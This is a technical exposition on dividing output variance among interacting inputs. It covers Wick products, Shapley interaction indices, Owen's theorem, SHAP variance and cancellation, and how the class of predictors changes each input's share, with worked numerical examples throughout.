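Probability theorists call this expression the Wick product of X and Y. It equals the product of the two inputs' deviations from their means, minus their covariance. Suppose X and Y are independent with means 1 and 2, and x₀ = 3 and y₀ = 5. The output of 15 then splits into an average of 2, a contribution of 4 from x₀, a contribution of 3 from y₀ and an interaction of 6.

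Redrawing one input at a time counts the whole interaction each time. If y stays at 5, redrawing x lowers the output by 10 on average, which is x's own contribution of 4 plus the interaction of 6. Redrawing only y lowers it by 9, which is y's own 3 plus the same 6. Redrawing both lowers it by 13, which is 6 less than the sum of the separate changes, because that sum counts the interaction twice. MacLeod and colleagues recommend this comparison for larger groups as a check that takes little compute. If the change from redrawing a whole group differs from the sum of the separate changes, the group contains interactions. If the two are equal, the group may still contain interactions that cancel out.

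The generalisation replaces the product with any function f and keeps the same subtractions. For independent inputs the result is the functional ANOVA term at the chosen point, which is 2x₁x₂ for (X₁ + X₂)². If X and Y are the same standard Gaussian variable, the formula for the Wick product gives z² − 1, the Hermite polynomial H₂(z).

The paper also defines a measure of the average interaction, which is the mean of f under the joint distribution minus its mean when X and Y are drawn independently. This measure generalises covariance. It can't replace a variance component because it is zero for any function when the inputs are independent. For example, it is zero for (X₁ + X₂)² with independent inputs, even though half of the variance comes from the interaction.

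A term's value at a single point can be positive or negative, but its variance component doesn't show which. Consider two functions of two independent fair bits: AND, which is 1 if both bits are 1, and OR, which is 1 if at least one is. In both functions, each main effect and the interaction account for a third of the variance. When both bits are 1, however, the interaction term is +¼ for AND and −¼ for OR. Here the sign distinguishes inputs that are both required, as in AND, from inputs that can substitute for each other, as in OR. MacLeod and colleagues give an example of substitution, a program that detects whether a sentence is French. Replacing one word with an English word barely changes its output, but replacing all of them does. They hope that unfamiliar interactions inside a deployed AI system could serve as a warning that it is behaving in a new way.

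*Interactions and computer experiments* recovers some of this information from the model runs that analysts already make to estimate Sobol' indices. The individual differences between runs show where interactions are most active and whether they are positive or negative. The paper also finds that no single method can always identify what kind of interaction produced the results, and recommends combining several.

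### Shapley values for pairs

The Shapley value itself also extends to pairs. The building block is the extra amount that inputs i and j add together, beyond what they add separately, when the inputs in T are already known:

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index averages Δ_ij(T) over the subsets T of the other inputs, giving each size of T the same total weight. Rabitti and Borgonovo (2019), in *A Shapley-Owen index for interaction quantification*, applied it to explained variance and named the result the Shapley-Owen effect. For independent inputs, Plischke and colleagues express a pair's effect as the pair's own variance component plus half of every three-input component that contains the pair, a third of every such four-input component, and so on.

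Rabitti and Borgonovo argue that Shapley-Owen effects can give insight into whether inputs act synergistically or antagonistically. When the inputs are independent, the sign of an effect can't show this, because the effect is a sum of variance components and is never negative. For example, AND and OR have the same Shapley-Owen effects. The sign can vary only when the inputs are dependent, and it may then reflect information they share.

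For (a₁X₁ + … + a_dX_d)², the choice of index makes no difference to the pairs. If q is the combined weight share of the inputs in T, then as a share of the output variance

Δ_ij(T) = (q + p_i + p_j)² − (q + p_i)² − (q + p_j)² + q² = 2p_ip_j.

This doesn't depend on T, so any weighted average of it is also 2p_ip_j, the pair's variance component. For (2X₁ + X₂)², every index gives the pair 0.32.

The entries for single inputs need more care. Shapley-Owen effects leave each input with its full Shapley share, which already contains half of each of its pair interactions. For (X₁ + X₂)² the two inputs and the pair each get ½, a total of 1.5. Three other indices avoid this double counting:

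- *n-Shapley values* come from Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. For n = 2, they keep the pair values of the Shapley interaction index and subtract half of them from each input involved.
- The *Shapley-Taylor index* gives every set below the largest reported size only what it adds when no other inputs are known. Sets of the largest size absorb everything else.
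- *Faith-Shap*, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, fits the entries by weighted least squares, so that the entries within each subset add up as nearly as possible to v of that subset.

All three indices give input i the share p_i² for the squared sum, and their entries add up to 1. More generally, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a function has no interactions of more than n inputs, all three indices of order n recover its component functions.

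They differ when a model has interactions among three inputs and the report stops at pairs. For example, in the degree-3 Hermite polynomial of three equally weighted inputs, a subset of size s explains (s/3)³ of the variance, so one input explains 1/27, two explain 8/27 and all three explain all of it. The variance components are then 1/27 for each input, 8/27 − 2/27 = 6/27 for each pair and 6/27 for the triple.

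| | Each input | Each pair | Triple | Sum of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance components | 1/27 | 6/27 | 6/27 | 1 |
| Shapley-Owen effects | 9/27 | 9/27 | 6/27 | 60/27 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 0 | 9/27 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap up to pairs | 0 | 9/27 | – | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor up to pairs | 1/27 | 8/27 | – | 1 |

The Shapley-Owen effect of a pair is the pair's own 6/27 plus half of the triple's 6/27, which is 1/3. Shapley-Taylor divides the triple's component equally among the three pairs, adding 2/27 to each. The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap add 3/27 to each pair instead. These additions total 9/27, more than the triple's 6/27, and the excess is subtracted from the single inputs, whose entries fall to zero even though each input explains 1/27 alone. The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap always agree for three inputs, but a four-input component adds a third of its value to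 each of its pairs under n-Shapley values with n = 2 and three tenths under Faith-Shap.

Which index is better depends on how the numbers will be used. For two inputs, the Faith-Shap entries add up to an explained variance of 9/27, close to the true 8/27, while the Shapley-Taylor entries add up to 10/27. For a single input, Shapley-Taylor is exact and Faith-Shap is off by 1/27. Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap with the example of a team of 11 people. One person alone earns nothing, and larger teams earn 1 unit per member, minus 0.2 for every pair of members. The full team therefore earns 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and the Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 is zero for every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which is much closer to the 1 and −0.2 in the earnings rule.

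The Shapley axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency no longer determine a unique index when extended to interactions. Each proposed index therefore needs a further condition, and Tsai and colleagues consider closeness to the value function v more natural than the alternatives.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, go further and argue that a single number per pair is the wrong kind of answer. In their test case, the output is 1 if an odd number of three fair bits are 1. Predicting the output better than chance requires knowing all three bits. When the unknown bits are redrawn at random, the expected squared error is ½ unless all three are known, when it is 0. They prove that the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a score of size ¼, although no pair has an effect by itself, while Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give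 each pair zero and so miss the joint effect.

The zeros are correct if the index also has an entry for the triple, because that entry receives the whole ½. If the index stops at pairs, the formulas in Tsai and colleagues give each pair 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and ¼ under Faith-Shap. The example is therefore a strong argument against stopping at pairs, but a weaker one against using single numbers. Aghilar and colleagues describe their theorem as an exact failure in a minimal case, not a universal impossibility.

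They instead propose three numbers for each input, based on how much it reduces the error when added to each possible set of other inputs. The unique part is the smallest reduction. The redundant part is the reduction the input achieves alone minus the smallest, and the synergistic part is the largest reduction minus the one the input achieves alone. In the three-bit example, each bit has unique and redundant parts of 0 and a synergistic part of ½.

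When inputs are independent, an input always adds least to the explained variance when it comes first and most when it comes last. Its unique part is then S_i, its redundant part is zero and its synergistic part is T_i − S_i. For (X₁ + X₂)² these are ¼, 0 and ½, which give the same information as the Sobol' pair S_i and T_i. The redundant part becomes useful when inputs are dependent or when one examines single predictions.

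### Number of terms, coordinates and scale

A complete report can be very long, since ten inputs have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 variance components. Saltelli and colleagues note that analysts seldom use the higher-order ones because there are so many. Computing them is also slow. Plischke and colleagues put the limit for their algorithm at about 20 inputs, and only if the model runs almost instantly.

One reply is that analysts don't have to report the whole list. For a hundred inputs, the Sobol' pair needs 200 numbers, two per input, compared with 5,050 for all single inputs and pairs. Interactions of more than two inputs are also commonly negligible, according to *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification*. An analyst can check this for a given model by measuring how much variance the single inputs and pairs leave unexplained,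 which is none for a squared sum but a good deal for a step function of a sum of many inputs.

A deeper difficulty is that interaction depends on what one chooses to call an input. If the sum X₁ + X₂ is itself the input, its square has no interaction at all. One doesn't even have to reduce the number of inputs to see this. Define

U = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and W = (X₁ − X₂)/√2.

U and W are again independent standard Gaussians, and (X₁ + X₂)² = 2U², so the interaction share falls from one half to zero and W has no effect. The product X₁X₂, which is pure interaction in the original inputs, becomes (U² − W²)/2, a sum of two main effects. *Optimally rotated coordinate systems for adaptive least-squares regression on sparse grids* (2018) uses this by looking for a rotation of the inputs that suits the function before fitting a regression to it.

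But main effects and Shapley shares also change with the coordinates. The Shapley shares for the square are one half each for X₁ and X₂, but 1 and 0 for U and W. The objection therefore applies to every method that attributes variance to inputs, including those that merge interactions into single scores. The problem often determines which coordinates to use. If X₁ and X₂ are the doses of two drugs, a doctor sets them separately and wants to know about each. When the inputs are statistical constructs that could just as well have been rotated, an interaction share means little unless the coordinates are reported with it.

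Interaction also depends on the scale of the output. The exponential exp(X₁ + X₂) is the product of two independent factors, each with a variance of e − 1 times its squared mean. Measured in units of the squared mean output, each main effect therefore has variance e − 1, and the interaction has variance (e − 1)². The interaction share is

(e − 1)² / [2(e − 1) + (e − 1)²] = (e − 1)/(e + 1) ≈ 0.46.

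The logarithm of the same output is X₁ + X₂, which has no interaction. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call such interactions removable and warn that psychological theories are often too vague to determine which scale applies. The choice of scale also matters for classifiers in machine learning. For a model that is linear on the log-odds scale, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that an input's Shapley value for a single prediction depends only on that input's own value. On the probability scale it depends on the values of all the inputs and on their variances.

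Single scores also depend on the scale of the output. The Shapley share of X₁ is 0.8 for 2X₁ + X₂ and 0.676 for its exponential. The practical question often determines which scale to use. Suppose that a disease affects 1 percent of people with neither of two exposures, 2 percent of those with only the first, 3 percent of those with only the second and 6 percent of those with both. The relative risks multiply, so there is no interaction on the log scale. But adding the separate increases would predict 40 cases among 1,000 people with both exposures, and there will be 60. A hospital that has to treat these patients needs to know about the 20 additional cases, so it needs the interaction on the original risk scale.

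Some interactions remain after any increasing transformation of the output. For example, raising X₁ from 0 to 1 raises (X₁ + X₂)² if X₂ = 3 but lowers it if X₂ = −3. An increasing transformation preserves the order of the outputs, so the transformed output would still rise in the first case and fall in the second. In a function without interactions, raising X₁ would change the output by the same amount in both cases.

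### Breaking a single score into parts

An analyst can also keep a single score for each input and show its parts. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, do this by applying the Shapley value to the scores. They keep input i present and treat its score as the worth of a game whose players are the other inputs. The Shapley value of input j in this game is its meta-attribution, which measures the influence of j on the score of i. The score of i when all the other inputs are absent is its individual effect. This effect and the meta-attributions always add up to the original score.

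With explained variance and the squared sum, the calculation is short. If only i and the inputs in a set S are present, the Shapley share of i is p_i² plus p_ip_j for each j in S. The full share therefore breaks down as

p_i = p_i² + the sum of p_ip_j over all other inputs j.

For (2X₁ + X₂)², this splits the 0.8 of X₁ into 0.64 and 0.16 and the 0.2 of X₂ into 0.04 and 0.16. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, when the original scores are Shapley values, the two influences between a pair of inputs add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor value, which here is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

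The method also works for scores that are not Shapley values, and the two inputs can then get unequal shares of their interaction. The paper's example is x₁ + x₁x₂², with absent inputs set to zero. Under Shapley values, x₁ and x₂ each get half of the interaction x₁x₂². Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes of the output along a straight line from zero to the actual inputs, gives a third of the interaction to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, in proportion to their powers. Both methods leave x₁ as the individual effect of the first input and x₁x₂² as the interaction of the pair, and differ only in how they divide that interaction between the two inputs.

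## The case for dividing each interaction equally

If each input is to have a single score and the scores are to add up to the output variance, the inputs must share the variance of their interactions. The Shapley effect divides each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) present this as a way to divide the variance of interactions, which first-order indices and total effects don't provide, although they prefer a proportional rule when inputs are correlated.

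### Owen's theorem

Owen proved in 2014 that, for independent inputs,

φ_i = the sum of σ²_T / |T| over all subsets T that contain i.

The proof uses the definition of the Shapley value, in which the inputs arrive in random order. Since v(S) is the sum of the variance components of the subsets of S, the component σ²_T enters the explained variance when the last member of T arrives, and that input receives all of it. Each of the |T| members is equally likely to be last, so each receives σ²_T / |T| on average. Summing over all T that contain a given input gives the formula.

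Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, present the result as a special case of a formula for any value function v. The formula uses a quantity m(T), calculated by adding and subtracting the values of the subsets of T with alternating signs, so that m({1}) = v({1}) and m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}). The Shapley value of input i is the sum of m(T)/|T| over the subsets T that contain i. When v is explained variance and the inputs are independent, m(T) is the variance component σ²_T. With correlated inputs the formula still holds, but m(T) can be negative and is no longer the variance of an interaction.

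The theorem also puts bounds on the Shapley effect. An input keeps its whole main effect and gets at most half of any interaction, so

S_i ≤ φ_i / Var(f) ≤ (S_i + T_i)/2 ≤ T_i.

Owen proved that an input's Shapley share lies between its first-order index and its total effect, and Plischke and colleagues lowered the upper bound to the midpoint of the two. In Sobol′'s eight-factor product, this lowers the upper bound for the first input from about 0.50 to 0.413. The exact share is 0.410, close to the midpoint because nearly all the interaction variance comes from pairs of inputs. The midpoint can also be far above the exact share. In a product of ten independent inputs with mean zero, each input has a first-order index of 0 and a total effect of 1, so the midpoint is 0.5, but the Shapley share is only 0.1.

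### Two value functions with the same Shapley effects

Explained variance is not the only reasonable way to value a set of inputs. Instead of asking how much variance the inputs in S explain alone, one can ask how much remains when they are unknown and all the others are known:

w(S) = E[Var(f | all inputs outside S)] = Var(f) − v(all inputs outside S).

The values from v and w can differ a lot. For (2X₁ + X₂)², with an output variance of 50, v gives X₁ a value of 32 and X₂ a value of 2, while w gives them 48 and 18. Song and colleagues proved that v and w nevertheless lead to the same Shapley effects, whether or not the inputs are independent.

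*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) traces this to a general fact about cooperative games. Suppose input i arrives after the inputs in S. What it adds to w is

w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) = v(all inputs outside S) − v(all inputs outside S except i).

This is also what i adds to v when the inputs arrive in the opposite order. Every order has exactly one reversal, so i's average contribution over all orders is the same for v and w. When the inputs are independent, the last input in a subset to arrive adds that subset's variance component to v, and the first to arrive adds it to w. Each input in the subset is as likely to arrive first as last.

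The Shapley effect is the same whether inputs are valued by v or w, which is a point in its favour. Replacing v by w turns the first-order index into the total effect, so an analyst who reports only one of these indices has to choose between v and w. Rules that divide the variance in proportion to each input's value alone also depend on that choice. For (2X₁ + X₂)², they give X₁ 94 percent of the variance under v and 73 percent under w.

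The choice between v and w does matter for estimation. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) notes that Song and colleagues recommend w for Monte Carlo work. Suppose an analyst estimates v({1}) for (X₁ + X₂)² by running the model three times at each of many values of X₁ and taking the variance of the averages. The true answer is 2, but noise in the averages raises their variance to 2 + 6/3 = 4. Estimating w avoids this bias because it needs only the sample variances within groups of runs, which are unbiased.

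### What the axioms require

Shapley effects are never negative and add up to the output variance. Owen and Prieur regard the first property as essential, because a negative score would rank an input that affects the output below one that has no effect. The Shapley value is the only allocation that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Owen claims only that, compared with Sobol' indices, it "seems like a more reasonable allocation".

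*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) considers rules that take a weighted average of what an input adds to each subset of the others. Any fixed weights satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom, and symmetry then requires the weights to depend only on the size of the subset. First-order indices put all the weight on the empty subset and total effects put it all on the full set of other inputs, so both satisfy these three axioms and only efficiency rules them out.

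Efficiency without symmetry still allows many ways to divide the variance. For instance, one could always add the inputs in the same order, which gives each interaction entirely to whichever of its inputs comes last. Requiring that every group of inputs receive at least what it explains alone does not narrow the choice much. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) notes that the Shapley value meets this condition whenever players add at least as much to larger teams as to smaller ones, which is true of explained variance with independent inputs. But for (2X₁ + X₂)², any division that gives X₁ between 64 and 96 percent of the variance also meets it.

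So equal division comes from symmetry, although symmetry can't produce it alone. X₁ and X₂ explain different amounts by themselves, and the axiom only covers inputs that add the same amount to every subset. Additivity is what brings it into play, because it lets us write the value function as a sum of three simpler ones:

- one worth 0.64 whenever S contains X₁;
- one worth 0.04 whenever S contains X₂;
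- one worth 0.32 only when S contains both.

In the last of these, neither input adds anything without the other, so by symmetry each receives 0.16. Giving X₁ more of the interaction would violate either symmetry or additivity. Weighted Shapley values violate symmetry and need weights from outside the value function, while proportional rules violate additivity.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticize the additivity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. They also describe a rule that satisfies every axiom except additivity. It gives nothing to inputs that never add anything and equal shares to all the others. For the explained variance of 2X₁ + X₂, this rule would give X₁ and X₂ half each,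 even though the inputs do not interact and X₁ contributes 80 percent. Kumar and colleagues accept that without additivity the scores may not be very informative even for additive models, but they object that the axiom does not make the scores equally meaningful for models with interactions.

### A weak input in a large interaction

It is unclear whether symmetry should still apply to the interaction when one input has most of the weight. In (2X₁ + X₂)², the weaker input gets 0.04 of the variance from its main effect and 0.16 from the interaction. The weaker the input, the larger the proportion of its score that comes from interactions. An input with a weight share of 1 percent explains only 0.01 percent of the variance alone, but its Shapley share is 1 percent, so 99 percent of its score comes from dividing interactions equally.

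There is a good argument for dividing the interaction equally even though X₁ has the larger weight. The interaction in (a₁X₁ + a₂X₂)² is 2a₁a₂X₁X₂, with variance 4a₁²a₂². Raising either weight by 1 percent raises this variance by about 2 percent, and setting either input to its mean of zero removes the term. The product therefore depends on both inputs in the same way, and the main effects already reflect X₁'s larger weight.

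The argument for equal division is weaker for a term like 3a₁²a₂H₂(X₁)X₂ in the degree-3 Hermite polynomial. The term's variance is proportional to a₁⁴a₂², so a 1 percent increase in the weight of X₁ raises it about twice as much as a 1 percent increase in the weight of X₂. This favours dividing the variance in proportion to each input's degree in the term.

But an input's degree depends on how it is recorded. X₁³X₂ has degree 3 in X₁. If the data file contains Y = X₁³ instead, the same output is YX₂, which has degree 1 in Y. Dividing the interaction according to degree would therefore give the input a different share, even though X₁ and Y carry the same information. Owen and Prieur show that Shapley effects stay the same under any such reversible transformation of a single input.

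Another way to derive the Shapley value makes its assumption about fairness easier to judge. Myerson showed in 1980 that the value follows from efficiency, applied to every subset of inputs, and one other axiom called balanced contributions, which requires that adding input j change the share of i by as much as adding i changes the share of j. For (2X₁ + X₂)², adding X₂ raises the share of X₁ from 0.64 to 0.80, and adding X₁ raises the share of X₂ from 0.04 to 0.20. Both shares rise by 0.16, but this is a 25 percent increase for X₁ and a 400 percent increase for X₂. Someone who thinks fairness is about ratios will object to this, and no theorem can show that they are wrong.

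Equal division is most persuasive when nothing about the problem favours one order of the inputs over another. But if a laboratory always measures X₁ before X₂, then X₁ removes 64 percent of the variance and X₂ removes the other 36 percent, and there is no reason to average in the reverse order, which never occurs. Kumar and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat, who drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

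### SHAP values and shares of variance

Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that SHAP values also divide interactions equally: with independent inputs, each of the k inputs in a functional ANOVA term gets 1/k of it. For (X₁ + X₂)² the interaction is 2x₁x₂, so the two SHAP values are

x₁² − 1 + x₁x₂ and x₂² − 1 + x₁x₂.

To summarise SHAP values over a whole data set, practitioners commonly average their absolute values. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, propose taking their variance instead. These variances differ from the Shapley effects, which are 4 and 4 here. The SHAP value of x₁ is the sum of x₁² − 1, which has variance 2, and x₁x₂, which has variance 1, so its variance is 3. The same is true of x₂, so the SHAP variances add up to 6, while the output variance is 8.

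The missing 2 comes from the covariance between the two SHAP values. Both contain x₁x₂, so their covariance is 1, and the variance of their sum is 3 + 3 + 2 × 1 = 8. In general, an input's SHAP value contains 1/k of each k-input interaction, and dividing a term by k divides its variance by k². The variances of the k shares therefore add up to only k × 1/k² = 1/k of the interaction's variance, and the covariances between the shares make up the rest.

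Using SHAP variance instead of Shapley effects can change the ranking of the inputs. For 0.6X₁ + X₂X₃, with independent standard Gaussian inputs, X₁ ranks first by SHAP variance (0.36, against 0.25 each for X₂ and X₃) but last by Shapley effects (0.36, against 0.5 each). SHAP variance gives less credit than Shapley effects do to inputs that act through interactions, and the more inputs an interaction has, the less credit each of them gets.

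The Shapley effects are still easy to recover from SHAP values: take the covariance of each input's SHAP value with the output. To see why, note that the error of a conditional mean is uncorrelated with the conditional mean itself, so

Cov(E[f | X_S], f) = Var(E[f | X_S]) = v(S).

An input's SHAP value is the usual Shapley average with E[f | X_S] in place of v(S). The covariance of E[f | X_S] with f is v(S), so the covariance of the SHAP value with f is the input's Shapley effect. This holds even when inputs are dependent, provided the SHAP values use true conditional means. Common SHAP software uses an approximation to these means when inputs are correlated.

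| | SHAP variances | Covariance of the two SHAP values | Covariances with the output | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (X₁ + X₂)² | 3 and 3 | 1 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| (2X₁ + X₂)² | 36 and 6 | 4 | 40 and 10 | 50 |

For (2X₁ + X₂)², X₁ is six times as important as X₂ by SHAP variance and four times as important by Shapley effect.

Applying the Shapley value a second time gives the same covariances. Owen and Prieur cite the result that if the members of a group are random variables and the group's worth is the variance of their sum, then each member's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. Taking the SHAP values as the members gives the last pair of covariances in each row.

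The covariances also matter when an analyst merges several inputs into one. Nohara and colleagues modelled the recovery of 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital, using inputs that included ten separate scores for daily activities. When they added the ten SHAP values together for each patient and then took the variance, the group became the second most important input. The group's variance includes twice the covariance of every pair in it. Shapley effects add up, so a group's total is the same whether the analyst merges the SHAP values before or after measuring importance. However, the activity scores were correlated, so some of their covariance may come from shared information rather than interactions.

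### When SHAP values cancel

The cancellation seen earlier in the SHAP values of (X₁ + X₂)² can also hide discrimination. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, imagine a university that admits applicants on the basis of gender g and department d alone. Each is +1 or −1, with g = −1 for men, and the university admits an applicant if

f = g + d − 2gd

is greater than zero. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. The main effects are then g and d, and the interaction is −2gd, so the SHAP values are g − gd and d − gd.

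| g | d | Output | SHAP value of g | SHAP value of d | Each input's share of the squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 8 |

The university rejects a woman with g = 1 and d = 1, and both of her SHAP values are 0. Yet a man applying to the same department would have an output of 2 and get in. Her gender's SHAP value is 0 because its main effect of +1 cancels its half of the interaction, which is −1.

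Variance components can't cancel, because none of them is negative. Here they are 1 for g, 1 for d and 4 for the interaction, so the output variance is 6 and each input has a Shapley effect of 3. Gender therefore accounts for half of the output variance. An auditor can at least see from this that gender matters, though not that its effect is reversed between departments.

Squaring does not fix the explanation for the rejected applicant. The last column of the table uses a value function that Borgonovo and colleagues discuss, which assigns each set of inputs the squared distance between the prediction from those inputs and the mean output. Its Shapley values average to the Shapley effect, here (0 + 2 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3. At g = d = 1 they are still zero, because the output there equals its mean.

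This example is a problem for single scores in general, not just for equal division. At g = d = 1 the two inputs are interchangeable, and their scores have to add up to the difference between the output and its mean, which is zero. Every rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry would therefore give both inputs 0, including rules that divide interactions unequally in other cases.

Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a second quantity next to each SHAP value, the Shapley residual. It is zero if the input adds the same amount to every subset of the others, and it grows as those amounts differ. In the admissions example, learning g = 1 raises the expected output by 1 when d is unknown and lowers it by 1 when d = 1 is known, so the residual is not zero. They also compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ when all three inputs equal 1. Every SHAP value is 1 in both models, but in the second model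 a small increase in x₂ changes the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁. In that model, the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are nonzero, while those of x₁ and of the pair {x₂, x₃} are zero, so the analyst can see that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

Borgonovo and colleagues identify a class of models in which cancellation cannot happen. They compare the output at two fixed points and split the change into main effects and interactions. If no term is negative whenever the inputs increase, each input's Shapley value lies between its main effect and its total effect, as in Owen's bracket. The admissions rule is outside this class because its interaction has the opposite sign to its main effects.

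### How far the critique reaches

Kumar and colleagues (2020) make a broader case against using Shapley values to explain predictions. They consider a product of d independent inputs with mean zero. Unless all the inputs are known, the expected output is zero, so each input's SHAP value is the output divided by d. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets ½, although one factor is a hundred times the other. Defenders of equal division can correctly answer that replacing either factor by its mean would make the product zero, but the scores don't show which value is unusually large.

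Some of the paper's other examples have little to do with interactions. One is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², which has a single standard Gaussian input and so no interaction to divide. The mean output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a SHAP value of 2. That output is the maximum, so raising x would lower it, but the person might think raising x would help if they read the SHAP value as the effect of changing x rather than a comparison with the average.

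Kumar and colleagues also argue that dividing credit ignores people's preference for some causes over others. In an example they take from work on the philosophy of explanation, beetles grow long wings only at certain temperatures and only if they have at least one of two mutations. People would name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Shapley effects can agree with this preference. If the right temperature and each mutation occur independently half of the time, the temperature gets 69 percent of the variance and each mutation gets 16 percent. The temperature gets a larger share, even though every interaction is divided equally, because its main effect is much larger.

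According to Herren and Hahn, Chen and colleagues replied to the critics in 2020 by arguing that nothing is wrong with the general approach and that users must work out which kind of Shapley value suits their problem. This depends heavily on users' judgment, and Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

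Borgonovo and colleagues give a more practical version of the reply, using a model that sets health insurance premiums. A customer who wants to know what drives their own premium needs values for that single prediction. A regulator or the insurer may care about the whole portfolio, where variance shares are the better guide. The inputs that matter most for one customer can differ from those that matter most for the portfolio. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend looking at the values for individual customers before averaging them, since an input can be important for a small group but hardly matter overall.

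## How the allocation changes with the class of predictors

So far the forecaster could use any function of the known inputs. Real forecasters are often limited to a smaller class of functions, such as straight lines, sums of curves or whatever their software fits. Each class explains a different amount of variance and so gives the inputs different shares.

Let Y be the output and let G be a predictor class that contains at least the constants. The explained variance of a subset relative to G is

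v_G(S) = Var(Y) − the smallest E[(Y − g(X_S))²] over all g in G that use only the inputs in S.

If G contains every function, the best g is the conditional mean and v_G is the explained variance v from the earlier sections. A smaller class can't explain more variance, so v_G(S) is at most v(S). Shapley values are computed from v_G in the same way as from v, but the shares add up to v_G of the full set, which can be less than Var(Y) even when the inputs determine the output exactly.

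### The square of a sum under four predictor classes

With independent standard Gaussian inputs, (X₁ + X₂)² has two main effects with variance 2 each and an interaction, 2X₁X₂, with variance 4. A linear predictor captures none of this variance. The covariance of the output with X₁ is E[X₁³] + 2E[X₁²X₂] + E[X₁X₂²] = 0. The covariance with X₂ is also 0 by symmetry, so the best linear predictor is a constant. An additive predictor, a sum of one-input functions, captures both squares but not the product. A regression with linear terms and the product X₁X₂, but no squares, captures only the product.

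| Predictor class | Explained by X₁ alone | Explained by X₂ alone | Explained by both | Shapley share of each input | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all |
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/4 | half |
| Linear terms and product | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 | half |
| Unrestricted | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1/2 | none |

Each input gets a quarter of the variance with both the additive class and the product class. With additive predictors, that quarter is entirely the input's main effect, while with the product class it is half of the interaction, and neither input explains any variance alone.

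For general weights, where p_i is the weight share of input i, the additive class gives the input its main effect, p_i². The product class gives it half of each of its pair interactions, and these halves add up to p_i(1 − p_i). The unrestricted share is the sum of the two, p_i.

| Predictor class | Share of input i, sum centred | (2X₁ + X₂)² | (X₁ + X₂ + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
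| Additive | p_i² | 0.64 and 0.04 | 3/8 and 3/8 |
| Linear terms and products | p_i(1 − p_i) | 0.16 and 0.16 | 3/8 and 3/8 |
| Unrestricted | p_i | 0.80 and 0.20 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

For (2X₁ + X₂)², additive predictors give X₁ and X₂ importance in a ratio of 16 to 1, the same as the first-order indices. The two inputs are equally important if the predictors can use only linear terms and products.

In the last column, the sum is shifted by m = 1. The shift adds linear terms with variance 8m² and raises the output variance to 8 + 8m², so linear predictors explain

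m² / (1 + m²)

of the variance. That is nothing at m = 0, half at m = 1 and 80 percent at m = 2. A linear analysis of the same formula can therefore be useless in one population and quite good in another.

With independent inputs and linear or additive predictors, a subset of inputs explains exactly the sum of what its members explain alone. In *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024) point out that in linear regression with uncorrelated features, each feature adds the same amount of explained variance in every order. First-order indices, total effects and Shapley shares therefore agree, and the dispute over how to divide interactions arises only when the predictor class can represent them.

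### A larger class can lower an input's share

In the table for (X₁ + X₂)², no input loses when the class grows. This is not true in general. Let X₂ be standard Gaussian and let

Y = X₁ = (X₂² − 1)/√2,

so that Y has variance 1. With linear predictors, X₁ explains everything. X₂ explains nothing, because X₂² and X₂ are uncorrelated. The shares are 1 and 0. With unrestricted predictors, X₂ also determines Y, so each input explains everything alone and adds nothing to the other. The shares are then ½ and ½.

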